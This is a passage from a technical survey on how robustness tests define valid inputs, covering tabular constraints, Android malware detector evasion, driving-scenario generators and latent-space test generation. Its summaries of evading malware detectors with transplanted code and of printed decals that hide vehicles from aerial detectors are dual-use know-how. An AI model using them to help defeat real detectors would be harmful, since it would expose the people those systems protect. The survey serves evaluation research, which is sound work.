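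The last two searches used the same rules and network, so a correct definition of *V* does not guarantee a good estimate of robustness. The scoring makes this worse, because an attack that produces only invalid inputs counts as a success for the model. CAPGD found valid failures for every seed on which its predecessor had succeeded, and for thousands of others. But on network traffic with 360 constraints, it found none in any of five models, while the evolutionary search found failures in three, so an evaluator who had run only CAPGD would have reported that all five withstood the attack.

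### Learning the rules from data

Writing rules by hand becomes difficult for a system like a water plant, where many sensors and valves affect each other. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reviews earlier attacks that learned simple logical rules from data. In *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025), Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues learn linear relations from records of normal operation.

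Imagine three sensors on a tank that measure how much water flows in, how much flows out and how much the stored volume rises. In normal operation, inflow minus outflow minus rise equals zero. With the weights written as *c* = (1, −1, −1), the weighted sum *x* · *c* is zero for every normal reading *x*. The method finds such weights without any knowledge of what the sensors measure. It calculates the null space of the table of normal readings, which is the set of all weightings that bring every row to zero. Because real measurements are noisy, a changed reading passes if

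(*x* + *δ*) · *c* ≤ *m* + *s*,

where *m* is the mean of *x* · *c* over the normal training data and *s* is its standard deviation.

On unseen data from a water treatment plant, the average of *x* · *c* was 0.0098 for normal readings and 0.1687 for anomalous ones. Nishad and colleagues take this gap as evidence that the relation is a meaningful constraint on normal readings. But the anomalous readings are also real measurements. If 5 units of water enter the tank, 3 leave and the volume rises by only 1, the tank may be leaking. The learned rule therefore seems to detect abnormal operation rather than impossible readings.

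This matters less in their experiments, where the seeds were normal readings and the goal was to cause false alarms, so a changed reading had to stay normal to keep its label. An evaluator testing whether the detector misses attacks would start from anomalous readings, and the rule would probably reject many of them before the search began.

The formula also accepts some impossible readings and rejects some normal ones for simpler reasons. It has no lower limit, so if 5 units enter, 3 leave and the volume rises by 4, the sum is −2 and the reading passes, even though the volume rose by more than the net inflow. The cut-off is one standard deviation above the mean, which excludes some of the normal readings used to set the rule, about 16% if the values follow a bell curve.

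Steinhöfel and Zeller also learn constraints from examples, but they check the constraints independently. Their tool proposes rules from a catalogue of common patterns and keeps those that fit the sample files. It then generates new files and drops a rule unless the program that reads the files accepts them all. A neural network that gives an output for every input cannot provide this check, because it never rejects anything.

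### When no program matches the features

If someone changes the term in a table of loans, it is easy to tell what the matching application form would look like, but it is much harder to work out what app would match a change to a malware detector's features. Drebin, a detector for Android apps, represents each app *z* as a long list *φ*(*z*) of ones and zeros that record whether the app contains features such as particular permissions, web addresses and pieces of code. Many apps can have the same list, and some lists match no working app.

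Suppose Drebin would pass a malicious app if the app also called a certain harmless system function. In the list, this means changing one 0 to a 1. In the app, the attacker has to add code that makes the call, supply valid parameters and import whatever the call depends on, and any of these additions can change other features. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call these extra changes side-effect features. If the attacker wants to change the list *x* by *δ*, the modified app *z*′ actually has the list

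*φ*(*z*′) = *x* + *δ* + *η*,

where *η* is the side effects. The attacker usually cannot calculate *η* in advance, and it can help or hurt the attack.

In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) define the attacker by a set of available transformations instead of a distance *ε*. They point out that victims never look at a program's binary code, so an attacker can alter as much of it as they like as long as the malware still works.

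A search over feature lists can still be useful. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that if the feature constraints allow everything a real program could do, and no feature list within those constraints fools the detector, then no real program will. But finding a list that fools the detector does not prove that a matching program exists.

They set four requirements for attacks on the program itself:

- The attacker must have a way to make each change automatically, such as adding code without removing any.
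- The program must keep its meaning. No general method can decide whether two programs behave identically, so the evaluator chooses a set of tests that both versions must pass.
- The result must be plausible, meaning that a person who inspects it would take it for an ordinary program.
- The changes must survive preprocessing, such as a tool that deletes code that never runs.

One attack transplants working pieces of code from harmless apps into malicious ones. Each piece sits behind a condition that is never true, so the added code changes the features extracted from the app but should never run.

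### Do the modified apps still work?

In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) checked whether apps modified in earlier attacks still did what the originals did. Previous researchers had mostly tested whether a modified app could be installed and opened. Scano and colleagues ran each original and its modified version on a real phone with the same simulated taps, and recorded the calls to system functions. They rejected the modified app if it crashed, ran any of the inserted code or failed to make a call that the original had made.

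An installation test wrongly accepts a very high proportion of invalid apps. The original code of Pierazzi and colleagues produced only 4 apps from 100 attempts against Drebin, and none of them ran. After one repair to the code, all 100 apps installed, but none of the 50 in a random sample ran properly. After a second repair, all 50 ran without crashing, but only 32 kept their original behaviour according to the paper's table, or 38 according to its text. Another attack, ADE, produced 100 apps that all installed, but only 8 of the 50 examined further kept their behaviour.

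DroidBreaker is also the name of the team's own attack, which makes smaller changes and leaves out any that would stop the app from building. It kept the original behaviour in 46 of 50 apps. Two of the other four broke whenever the researchers unpacked and rebuilt them, even without changes. The remaining two may have been wrongly rejected, because the monitoring software could not record all their calls. Counting only working apps considerably lowers the success rates of some attacks. The estimated rate for AdvDroidZero, an earlier method, falls from 84% to 48% against Drebin on one dataset.

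Scano and colleagues keep the first two of the four requirements but argue that the others should not be strict, because an attacker who gets past the detector has succeeded even if an analyst would later find the app odd. They cite Gilmer and colleagues, who had found no real attack that needed to be imperceptible. Pierazzi and colleagues had claimed that transplanted code looks plausible and that obfuscated code, which is deliberately made hard to read, does not. Scano and colleagues object that no study had asked analysts to judge the resulting apps.

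Pierazzi and colleagues define plausibility by human judgement, so the missing evidence is a serious problem for that requirement. Whether to drop it depends on the system. If no person reviews the apps that a detector passes, requiring plausibility excludes attacks that would work. In lending, an implausible application is a weaker attack because people may review the decisions. Simonetto and colleagues cite research with a major bank in which staff could catch suspicious applications by hand.

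The dispute over preprocessing is partly about how long a result should last. Scano and colleagues say that no machine-learning malware detector yet removes the kinds of change in question, and that doing so would be difficult. Pierazzi and colleagues had already argued that attacks relying on fragile features are the first to stop working when a detector improves. An evaluator measuring today's detector can reasonably ignore preprocessing that the detector doesn't do, but should expect the result to become outdated quickly.

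### Applications that obey every rule

A loan application can satisfy every rule and still be a bad test. If the search changes the term from 36 to 60 months, the repair lowers the instalment from 332.14 to 222.44 euros, and the fields are consistent again. But the label in the Lending Club data records whether the borrower repaid the original loan. Someone who could not afford 332 euros a month might manage 222, so "approve" may now be the right answer. CAPGD's final check would still count that answer as a failure, because it relies on the seed's label. The limit *ε* is supposed to prevent this, but it only measures how far the numbers have moved and doesn't account for how the change affects the borrower's chance of repaying.

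Explicit rules also don't account for how common an input is. A bound applies to each field separately, so a valid application can combine the highest income in the training set with the smallest loan, even if no real applicant has ever had that combination. In the toy language, a program with one declaration followed by a thousand repetitions of "print a" is as valid as any other. The rules guarantee only that an input is well-formed and consistent in the respects that someone thought to write down.

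## How do hand-built generators and simulators define valid inputs?

Rules like those for loan applications work because each field means something by itself. A single pixel doesn't, so it is hard to write constraints that separate pictures of roads from other grids of pixels. Testers can instead choose a few meaningful quantities, such as how sharply a road bends or where a car is parked, and write a program that turns them into an image or a simulation. This program is a generator. If *θ* is one setting of its parameters, Θ is the set of settings the tester allows and *g* is the program, then

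*V* = {*g*(*θ*) : *θ* in Θ}.

The valid set is whatever the program can produce, and the search changes the parameters *θ* instead of pixels. A simulator also removes much of the oracle problem. It has to place every car before drawing it, so each image comes with the cars' correct locations.

### Redrawing a digit

Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, applied this idea to handwritten digits. Their tool, DeepJanus, looks for pairs of similar images, one that a classifier reads correctly and one that it misreads. It works as follows:

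1. Take an MNIST digit that the classifier reads correctly, convert it to black and white, smooth it, and trace it as a chain of curves.
2. Make two copies and move one randomly chosen point in one of them by a small random distance.
3. Redraw the curves as a 28-by-28 greyscale image. If the result is identical to its parent or to the other copy, try a different move.
4. Run the classifier on both images. For each one, take its confidence in the right digit and subtract its highest confidence in any wrong digit.
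5. Multiply the two margins. The product is negative only if the classifier gets one image right and the other wrong, so the search favours low products.
6. Store pairs with a negative product. If a new pair closely resembles a stored one, keep whichever pair has the more similar images. Then return to step 2 with the most promising pairs.

The curves are Bézier curves, which designers use to draw smooth shapes. A typical segment runs from a start point *P*₀ to an end point *P*₃, while two control points, *P*₁ and *P*₂, pull it to the side:

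*B*(*t*) = (1 − *t*)³*P*₀ + 3(1 − *t*)²*t* *P*₁ + 3(1 − *t*)*t*² *P*₂ + *t*³*P*₃, for *t* from 0 to 1.

Moving any of these points bends the segment smoothly, so a few moves cannot produce the static that fooled classifiers in 2014. But many small moves can close the gap in a 5 until it looks like a 6, so the generator does not guarantee that an input keeps its seed's label. People did not recognise the seed's digit in some of the results.

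Riccio and Tonella tested a classifier with 99.1% accuracy and a poorly trained one with 84.3%. DeepJanus had to move further from a reference digit, on average, to make the better classifier fail. DLFuzz, a tool that changes pixels directly, showed no significant difference between the two classifiers. This is some evidence that redrawing gives a more informative test, but DeepJanus also searches for varied failures and DLFuzz doesn't, which could explain part of the result.

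### Generating roads and traffic scenes

DeepJanus also generates roads for a simulated car that steers using camera images. The program draws each starting road as a smooth two-lane curve through ten control points about 25 metres apart. The road must fit inside a fixed-size square, start and end in different places, and never cross itself. The car fails if it leaves its lane.

Riccio and Tonella compared a car trained only on one wavy road with a car trained on a more varied set. DeepJanus stored 229 failing roads for the first car and 142 for the second. They then applied an American highway guideline, which requires a bend radius of at least 47 feet at the car's speed of 15 mph. Only 56 of the first car's failing roads and one of the second's met it. This extra rule made a moderately better car look almost faultless, although the counts are not failure rates, because DeepJanus is designed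 to collect varied borderline cases. Whether the rule belongs in the specification depends on where the car will drive. A car that must also use tight ramps in car parks needs to be tested on some of the roads that the guideline excludes.

Scenes with several vehicles need more rules. Placing 12 cars at random would leave some facing sideways and others overlapping, as Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Scenic*, point out. Scenic is a programming language for describing such scenes. A short program in it might be:

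```
ego = Car
other = Car offset by (Range(-3, 3), Range(15, 30)),
        facing Range(10, 20) deg relative to roadDirection
require (distance from ego to other) > 20
```

The first line puts the car under test, called the ego car, at a random point on a road, facing along it. The next two lines put another car 15 to 30 metres ahead, up to 3 metres to either side, and turned 10 to 20 degrees from the road's direction. The last line is a hard requirement, so Scenic has to reject a scene if a random draw puts the cars only 16 metres apart. Writing `require[0.9]` instead would make the requirement soft, so it must hold with at least 90% probability.

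By default, Scenic also requires objects to stay inside the mapped area, not overlap, and be visible from the ego car. The program therefore defines both *V* and a probability for each scene in it. In moving scenes, each vehicle can have a behaviour, such as waiting until the ego car comes within 15 metres and then driving along its lane. A requirement can apply at every moment or at least one moment, and Scenic discards any simulation that breaks it.

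### Crashes that no driver could avoid

If the search can control other vehicles, it can easily cause a crash by steering one into the tested car at the last moment. When every seed has such a crash among its valid neighbours, worst-case robustness is zero for every system and can't be used to distinguish good driving systems from bad ones.

Limiting the vehicles around the tested car to physically possible movements helps only a little, because swerving into oncoming traffic is physically possible too. STRIVE, the method Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021) present in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, also penalizes implausible driving and crashes among the other vehicles. It starts from a recorded traffic scene and searches for changes to all the other vehicles' movements that make one of them hit the tested car. It uses a model trained on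 real traffic to measure how plausible each vehicle's movements are.

STRIVE then runs a second search, which keeps the other vehicles on roughly the same paths and looks for a safe path for the tested car. If it finds none, the researchers discard the scene. Against a simple rule-based driving program, the first search caused crashes in 27.4% of scenes, compared with 1.2% before the changes. The second search found a safe path in 86.8% of those crashes.

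The team also built an attacker that followed vehicle physics and avoided harsh acceleration but had no traffic model. In scenes where both methods caused a crash, this attacker accelerated twice as hard on average as STRIVE's, and the team found an escape in 73.4% of cases, compared with 83.5% for STRIVE. The traffic model helps, but it constrains the attacking vehicle least, because STRIVE reduces the penalty for unusual driving almost to zero for whichever vehicle is closest to hitting the tested car. It does this because the recorded traffic contained no crashes, and a strong penalty made crashes hard to produce.

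The escape search may wrongly reject a scene by missing a path that exists. It can also wrongly accept one, because it plans with the other vehicles' future movements already fixed and so can find an escape that a driver would have needed foresight to choose.

Looking for escapes beyond the tested program's abilities was still useful. The program could not change lanes, and most of the head-on crashes used for tuning happened under every setting the researchers tried. If they had counted a scene as solvable only when some setting of the program avoided a crash, they would have discarded the evidence of this flaw.

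### Scoring by regret

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, avoid a separate check by changing what the search tries to maximise. They wanted to generate mazes for training an agent. A search that only lowered the agent's score had every reason to wall off the goal. In their method, PAIRED, a second agent attempts the same maze, and the search maximises the difference between the two scores, called regret:

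regret(*θ*) = *U*(second agent, *θ*) − *U*(tested agent, *θ*),

where *U* is an agent's score in the environment that *θ* describes. If nobody can reach the goal, both agents score zero and the maze earns nothing.

The same calculation works for crashes. Suppose a van pulls out and blocks the road ahead of a car travelling at 13 m/s (47 km/h), with no room to swerve. Both drivers can brake at 6.5 m/s². The second driver brakes at once and stops in 13 metres. The tested car starts braking 0.6 seconds later.

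| | Van 20 m ahead | Van 8 m ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Second driver | Stops in time | Hits the van at 8.1 m/s |
| Tested car | Hits the van at 3.2 m/s | Hits the van at 12.9 m/s |
| Regret if avoiding a crash scores 1 and crashing scores 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Regret if the score is minus the impact speed | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Regret if avoiding a crash also earns 20 points | 23.2 | 4.8 |

A search that only counted crashes would treat the two scenes alike. With a pass-or-fail score, regret is higher in the solvable scene. But if the score depends only on impact speed, regret is higher in the unsolvable scene, because the second driver crashes more gently. A large enough bonus for avoiding the crash corrects this. Dennis and colleagues prove a related result for training. If some agent can succeed wherever success is possible, and the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the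 differences among successes or among failures, then minimising the worst-case regret selects such an agent. The 20-point bonus meets the condition on the scores, since no two crashes here can differ by more than 13 points.

In the paper's experiments, agents trained with PAIRED solved a labyrinth they had never seen in 40% of attempts, compared with 10% for agents trained against the search that only lowered their score. The main weakness for testing is that if the second agent also fails a hard but solvable scene, the regret is zero and the search misses a real flaw.

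### Which driver sets the standard?

Scenario generators from 2026 still use escape checks and comparison drivers, but they disagree about how good the driver should be. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) counts a crash as avoidable if, at any instant, the car has at least 5 metres of space to the side or a clear distance ahead of more than

*v*²/(2*a*) + 1.5 metres,

where *v* is its speed and *a* is 6.5 m/s². For the car in the example, this distance is 14.5 metres, so the crash at 20 metres is avoidable. The formula leaves no time to react. A driver who takes 0.75 seconds to start braking needs 22.75 metres to stop, and would hit the van harder than the tested car did. The words "at any instant" are also very permissive, since the road may have been clear just before the van pulled out. *Teach-to-Crash* treats the result only as weak evidence that the driving system could have done better.

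Cui, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR*, build the check into every move. Twice a second, a model of normal traffic ranks 3,969 combinations of acceleration and turning for the attacking vehicle. SaFeR keeps the 20 most likely and picks the one that brings the attacker closest to the tested car while still leaving an escape. To define an escape, the researchers set *h*(*s*) to −1 when the vehicles are safely apart in situation *s*, and to a large positive number when they are too close. The value of a situation is then

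*V*ₕ(*s*) = min over *π* of max over *t* of *h*(*s*ₜ),

where *π* is a way of driving the tested car and *s*ₜ is the situation at time *t*. The value is negative only if some way of driving keeps the vehicles apart throughout. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) applies a similar filter to whole paths, choosing the most dangerous one from those that leave the tested car a solution.

SaFeR cannot calculate this value exactly, so a neural network estimates it from 300,000 simulated interactions. If all 20 likely moves seem to make a crash unavoidable, SaFeR still picks the least bad one, so it can still produce an unavoidable crash. SaFeR's limits can also exclude real behaviour. The attacker can brake at no more than 5 m/s², less than the 6.5 m/s² that *Teach-to-Crash* assumes a car can manage, so an attacker driving in front can never make a full emergency stop.

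A third approach takes the standard from regulation. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, count a crash against the tested system only if a model of the careful and competent driver in UN Regulation 157 would have avoided it. They train the attacking vehicle to cause such crashes. In city traffic, this model would have avoided 88.7% of the crashes their method caused, and two alternative driver models would have avoided 79.7% and 97.1%. Of these crashes, 73.8% were avoidable under all three models and 2.2% under none.

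By this standard, few of STRIVE's crashes count as failures of the tested system, although Rempe and colleagues found escape paths for most of their own STRIVE crashes. The two teams tested different driving programs, but their different definitions of an avoidable crash probably explain much of the gap. An escape path may involve steering and foresight, while the careful-driver models mainly brake. This also makes the regulatory standard less suitable where steering matters. On roundabouts, the share of avoidable crashes fell to 57.5%, partly because braking resolves fewer conflicts there, according to Xiao and colleagues. An evaluator who wants a system to outperform careful drivers should also keep the crashes that such drivers could not avoid but a system that reacts faster could.

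### Patterns that a printer can produce

A generator can also limit the materials available to an attacker. Someone might stick a printed pattern on a truck's roof to try to hide the truck from a drone. Researchers usually test such patterns by pasting them into digital images, where the search for a pattern can include colours that no printer produces.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it, and found that the printed colours were on average 46% less vivid than the requested ones. They then optimised two kinds of pattern, using the same 17 settings for both. One kind used evenly spaced digital colours and the other used colours from the scan. They ran each search three times and tested the patterns on 2,534 rendered views of three vehicles that the searches had not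 used.

The table gives the share of vehicles that a model detected at first but missed after the researchers added a pattern. The plain decal is an ordinary design of the same size, which shows how much any sticker reduces detection.

| Model | Digital colours | Measured colours | Plain decal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101, which labels every pixel | 65.5% | 77.5% | 17.3% |
| SegFormer-B0, which labels every pixel | 10.6% | 14.7% | 0.1% |
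| CLIPSeg, asked to find "a car" | 55.3% | 43.4% | 32.6% |
| YOLOv8n, which draws boxes around objects | 6.2% | 4.4% | 3.7% |

The measured colours clearly strengthened the attack on three of the six models that label pixels with fixed categories. They weakened it on CLIPSeg, which labels whatever the user describes, and on two of the four models that draw boxes.

Shrinking *V* cannot lower a system's true worst-case robustness. The restriction's apparent benefit to the attacker doesn't contradict this, because neither set of colours contains the other and the searches targeted only two of the models. When the researchers did shrink the set, by limiting the fine detail, colour and design of a smaller pattern, the pattern's success against SegFormer-B0 fell from 4.2% to 0.1%.

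They suspected that duller colours had helped by steering the search towards patterns that survive being photographed from a distance. Eleven further patterns did not support this. Neither vividness nor the number of colours explained the results. Three random palettes with similar vividness and the same number of colours had success rates ranging from 3.5% to 13.6%. An evaluator therefore can't replace a printer's measured colours with a generic set of muted ones.

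The researchers also printed the pattern, put it on two die-cast model vehicles, and photographed them with and without it. In 21 pairs of photographs taken within the simulated range of heights, the pattern never made a model that draws boxes miss the vehicle. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of no successes in 21 independent trials is (1 − *p*)²¹. That chance is 5% when *p* is 13.3%, so the test cannot rule out the 12.1% that the simulation had predicted. The evidence is even weaker because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions. Counting each position once would raise the limit from 13.3% to about 35%. Shrestha and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested no full-size vehicles outdoors and took photographs only from almost directly above.

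### What simulators add and leave out

A hand-built generator falsely accepts an input when it produces something that could not occur in the real world. Digital pasting can place one sticker across a truck's cab, its cargo bed and the empty space between them. A simulator that replays recorded traffic can make a following car hit the tested car when the tested car brakes, because the recorded car doesn't react. A failure in either case is not good evidence about the tested system.

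Errors in the rendering are harder to notice. Fremont and colleagues leave rendering to the simulator, so one Scenic program can produce different images in different simulators. In the tests with printed patterns, before the researchers added any pattern, a model that labels pixels found the vehicle in 1,800 of 2,534 rendered images but in only 5 of 24 photographs of die-cast models. The researchers could not tell whether the size or the appearance of the die-cast models caused the difference.

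A tester can check a simulated failure by looking for the same scene in real data. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (2021) uses a Scenic program as a search query for labelled images, so that a tester can run the system on real scenes that match the program. The method covers only still scenes, and it can't help when nobody has recorded a match.

If a generator lacks a parameter, it falsely rejects the valid inputs that depend on it, and a longer search will not find them. DeepJanus's roads have no hills, fog or other traffic, so a car that fails in fog can pass every test. STRIVE includes only cars and trucks, so it could never generate the pedestrian in Tempe. Scenic requires every object to be visible by default, which would exclude a child hidden behind a parked van unless the tester turns the rule off for the child.

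Adding the missing parameters takes expert work. Zohdinasab (2024), in *Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems*, notes that people have to build a new input model for each kind of data, which limits where testers can use this approach. A model of a digit needs only a few curves, but a model of a dog photograph would need parameters for the dog's fur and posture, the lighting and the background.

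## Can a model learned from data define the valid inputs?

Testers can have a program learn the parameters of a dog photograph from a large collection of photographs instead of writing them by hand. They can then search those parameters as DeepJanus searches the curves of a digit. This works as a definition of *V* only if the program produces roughly what can really occur.

The idea assumes that real data occupy only a small part of the input space. A 28-by-28 grid filled with random greys will almost certainly look like static. Real 5s differ from each other in only a few ways, such as slant, width and stroke thickness, and each of these varies smoothly. If the input space were a room, the 5s would form a thin, curved sheet in it, and nearly every other point would be noise. This sheet is the data manifold. A position in the room takes 784 numbers, one for each pixel, but a position on the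 sheet takes perhaps only ten. Those few numbers are latent coordinates, and their possible values make up the latent space.

A learned generator *g* turns latent coordinates *z* into an input. The valid set is again every input the generator can make from the coordinates the tester allows, but nobody chose what those coordinates mean.

### Three kinds of learned generator

- A variational autoencoder (VAE) has two networks. The encoder compresses an image into a small range of latent coordinates, and the decoder rebuilds the image from a point in that range. Training penalises poor copies and also penalises ranges that stray far from a standard bell curve. The second penalty packs the images together, so a random point usually decodes to something plausible.
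- A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a second network that tries to tell generated images from real ones. The generator's latent coordinates are random numbers. A basic GAN has no encoder, so a search usually starts from a random point instead of a real image.
- A diffusion model learns to undo noise. Training adds noise to real images in many small steps, and the network learns to reverse them. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. The starting noise serves as the latent coordinates, often together with a class name or a text prompt.

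To search from a seed, a tester encodes it, shifts its coordinates slightly, decodes the result and runs the system on it, keeping the shifts that make the system do worse. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, write this search next to the ordinary one:

- Pixel search: maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) over *δ*, with ‖*δ*‖∞ ≤ *ε*.
- Latent search: maximise *L*(*f*(dec(enc(*x*) + *ζ*)), *y*) over *ζ*, with ‖*ζ*‖∞ ≤ *η*.

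Here *L* measures the system's error, *y* is the seed's label, and enc and dec are the encoder and decoder. The limit *η* applies to each latent coordinate, as *ε* does to each pixel. Stutz and colleagues set both limits to 0.3, but these limits are not comparable, because a small latent shift can tilt the whole digit and change many pixels greatly.

The decoder rarely reproduces the seed *x* exactly, so even with *ζ* = 0 the latent search usually tests a slightly altered copy. A tester should check that the system's output for this copy is correct before attributing a failure to the shift.

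### Are failures on the manifold ordinary errors?

Measuring the distance to a manifold is hard when its location is unknown, so Stutz and colleagues built a dataset whose manifold they knew. They took the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them. Each image's true coordinates were its letter, its font and the settings of those changes. For real datasets of handwritten characters, clothing and faces, they trained a separate generator for each class, each combining a VAE with a GAN.

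Pixel search produced letters that lay clearly off the manifold. The nearest image on the manifold was almost always the seed itself, so the search had moved almost straight off the manifold. A simple explanation is that a well-trained network's error is low and nearly flat along the manifold, so the gradient points away from it.

Latent search also found failures, though with more difficulty, for example by removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. Stutz and colleagues argued that such failures are ordinary generalisation errors, the mistakes any network makes on new examples from the same source. They tested this by training networks on between 250 and 40,000 images, with five networks for each amount. More training data lowered the test error and made latent search less successful, but hardly affected pixel search.

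This is good evidence that the two quantities are closely linked, but they are not the same. Test error is an average over images as they naturally occur, while the search looks for the worst image near each seed, however rare. The link was also weaker for clothing, where the generator's failures were less like real errors. Still, the experiment suggests that a latent search mostly tests how well a system has learned its task, while a pixel search mostly tests how it reacts to inputs that would never occur in the task.

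### Searching without a seed

A latent search doesn't need a seed at all. Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, trained a GAN that takes a class as well as random numbers, so that it can draw a new 7 on request. Their search starts at a random point and minimises a sum of three penalties:

1. The first is high when the tested classifier has little confidence in a wrong answer.
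2. The second grows as the search moves away from its starting point, which keeps it from returning the same image every time.
3. The third is high when an auxiliary classifier, trained along with the generator, no longer recognises the intended class.

Song and colleagues had no seed label to rely on, so they paid five online workers to label or reject each image and took the majority vote. On real MNIST digits, this vote matched the correct label 99.6% of the time.

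Song and colleagues attacked two digit classifiers with certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof that small changes cannot fool the classifier on most images. For the stronger classifier, the proof guaranteed that changing each pixel by up to 0.1 of its range could fool it on at most 5.8% of images. Song and colleagues generated 1,000 images per digit that this classifier misclassified, and the workers gave 88.8% of them the intended label.

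These percentages are not directly comparable. The 5.8% is the share of real images on which an attacker might be able to make the classifier fail. The search, by contrast, kept only images the classifier got wrong, and people accepted 88.8% of those as valid. The generator had wrongly accepted the other 11.2%, and for the digit 1 it had wrongly accepted 42.7%. Song and colleagues also point out that they did not break the proof, since it covers only small changes.

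They then raised the limit on pixel changes until an ordinary pixel attack fooled the same classifier about as often as the generated digits did, and showed people pairs of images, one real and one adversarial. People identified the adversarial image 87.6% of the time when it came from the pixel attack and 78.2% of the time when it was generated. The generated digits were harder to spot, but people still did well above the 50% expected from guessing.

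In *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2021) moved the proof into latent space. They attached a learned generator *g* to the front of the tested network *f* and gave the combined network to a verifier, a program that tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a region. The verifier then has to prove that *f*(*g*(*z*)) is acceptable for every *z* in a chosen box, so it no longer spends effort on static. They tried this with seven existing tools, two tested networks and 93 learned models of the data, and the counterexamples resembled the data much more closely than those found without a generator.

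Such a proof covers only what the generator can produce. If the generator never produces a 7 with a crossbar, the proof doesn't cover crossed 7s, even though people write them every day. A proof over all small pixel changes doesn't depend on a generator, but it can fail because of an image no camera would produce.

A fixed generator is also easier to defend against. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) reports that a classifier quickly becomes resistant to Song and colleagues' search when it is trained on the failures the search finds. The same training did not stop a generator that kept learning from the classifier it was attacking. This continued learning makes the attack stronger, but it makes the valid set depend on the system being tested, so two systems' scores may not be comparable.

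### More failures or better ones?

Later methods mostly differ in how they move through latent space. SINVAD, which Kang, Feldt and Yoo introduced in 2020, makes step-by-step changes to the coordinates of a VAE, guided by the tested system's answers. Mimicry (2025) uses StyleGAN, a type of GAN whose coordinates enter at several layers, with early layers controlling overall shape and later ones fine detail. It works as follows:

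1. Generate an image of one class from random coordinates.
2. Run the tested classifier and note its second choice.
3. Generate coordinates for an image of that second class.
4. Mix the two sets of coordinates, using an evolutionary search to find the mixture that brings the image to the point where the classifier's answer changes.

The choice of generator matters more as the images become more complex. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) compared VAEs, GANs and diffusion models on five classification tasks, with 364 human evaluations of the results. VAEs were good enough for simple images such as MNIST digits. On ImageNet photographs, diffusion models produced more images that were both valid and misclassified.

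How far the search moves matters as well. Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, encode a seed and an "anchor", a real image from another class, and move part of the way from one to the other:

*z*′ = *z* + (*E*/10)(*a* − *z*),

where *a* is the anchor's coordinates and *E* is the number of tenths to travel. Their tool, LATTE, then replaces the result with the nearest entries in a learned list of codes before decoding it, to keep the image close to the manifold. Moving further produced more failures, but the gains began to level off after three or four tenths, while the images kept drifting away from their seeds. The team settled on three tenths.

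At that setting, LATTE found 2,982 failures in one MNIST classifier, compared with 2,451 for Mimicry and 322 for SINVAD on the same budget. Its images also stayed closest to their seeds, as measured by a separate vision network. But any change in the classifier's prediction counted as a failure, and nobody checked whether the original labels still fit. If the prediction changed, a 4 moved three tenths of the way towards a 9 was counted whether it was still a clear 4 or had become ambiguous.

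Duan and colleagues also count images on which two classifiers disagree, much as compiler testers compare the results of two compilers. On MNIST, LATTE found 2,756 such images among 10,000, compared with 264 for SINVAD. An image halfway between a 4 and a 9 is like a C program with undefined behaviour, because two different answers may both be acceptable. Csmith avoids generating such programs, but these searches tend to move towards such images.

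Validity doesn't always come at the cost of finding fewer failures. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, added a setting called truncation to Mimicry. It pulls every set of coordinates *w* towards the average *w̄*:

*w*′ = *w̄* + *ψ*(*w* − *w̄*).

With *ψ* = 0.6, for example, a coordinate that lies 2 units from the average moves to 1.2 units from it. For each setting, the team collected 25 failures and asked two people whether each image was a valid example of its class. These are the results for MNIST:

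| *ψ* | Starting points tried | Failures that people accepted | Accepted failures per 100 starting points | Variety of accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no truncation) | 504 | 11 of 25 | 2.2 | 0.194 |
| 0.8 | 461 | 16 of 25 | 3.5 | 0.215 |
| 0.6 | 455 | 20 of 25 | 4.4 | 0.152 |
| 0.5 | 448 | 17 of 25 | 3.8 | 0.143 |

The last column is the average perceptual distance between images. Moderate truncation raised both the share of valid failures and the rate of finding them. Its main drawback was less variety. The rise from 11 to 20 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller differences could be, since each setting had only 25 images. For pictures of clothing, people accepted 23 of 25 even without truncation, so there was little room for improvement.

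HyNeA, the diffusion-based method of Weissl and colleagues, is meant to produce valid failures by controlling the generator more closely. It attaches a trainable copy of part of a diffusion model to the frozen original. For each test, it adjusts the copy's weights until the classifier gives a chosen wrong answer, and a penalty on pixel differences keeps the result close to the first image. Because HyNeA follows gradients, it needed fewer than 30 runs of the tested classifier per ImageNet image on average, compared with about 2,500 for Mimicry. Weissl and colleagues also ran the diffusion search from the 2025 benchmark, which they call GIFTbench.

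| Method | Images that fooled the classifier | Images that kept their label, according to people | Realism, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | 100% | 78.7% | 0.75 |
| GIFTbench | 100% | 46.3% | 0.44 |
| Mimicry | 82% to 95% | 28.7% | 0.39 |

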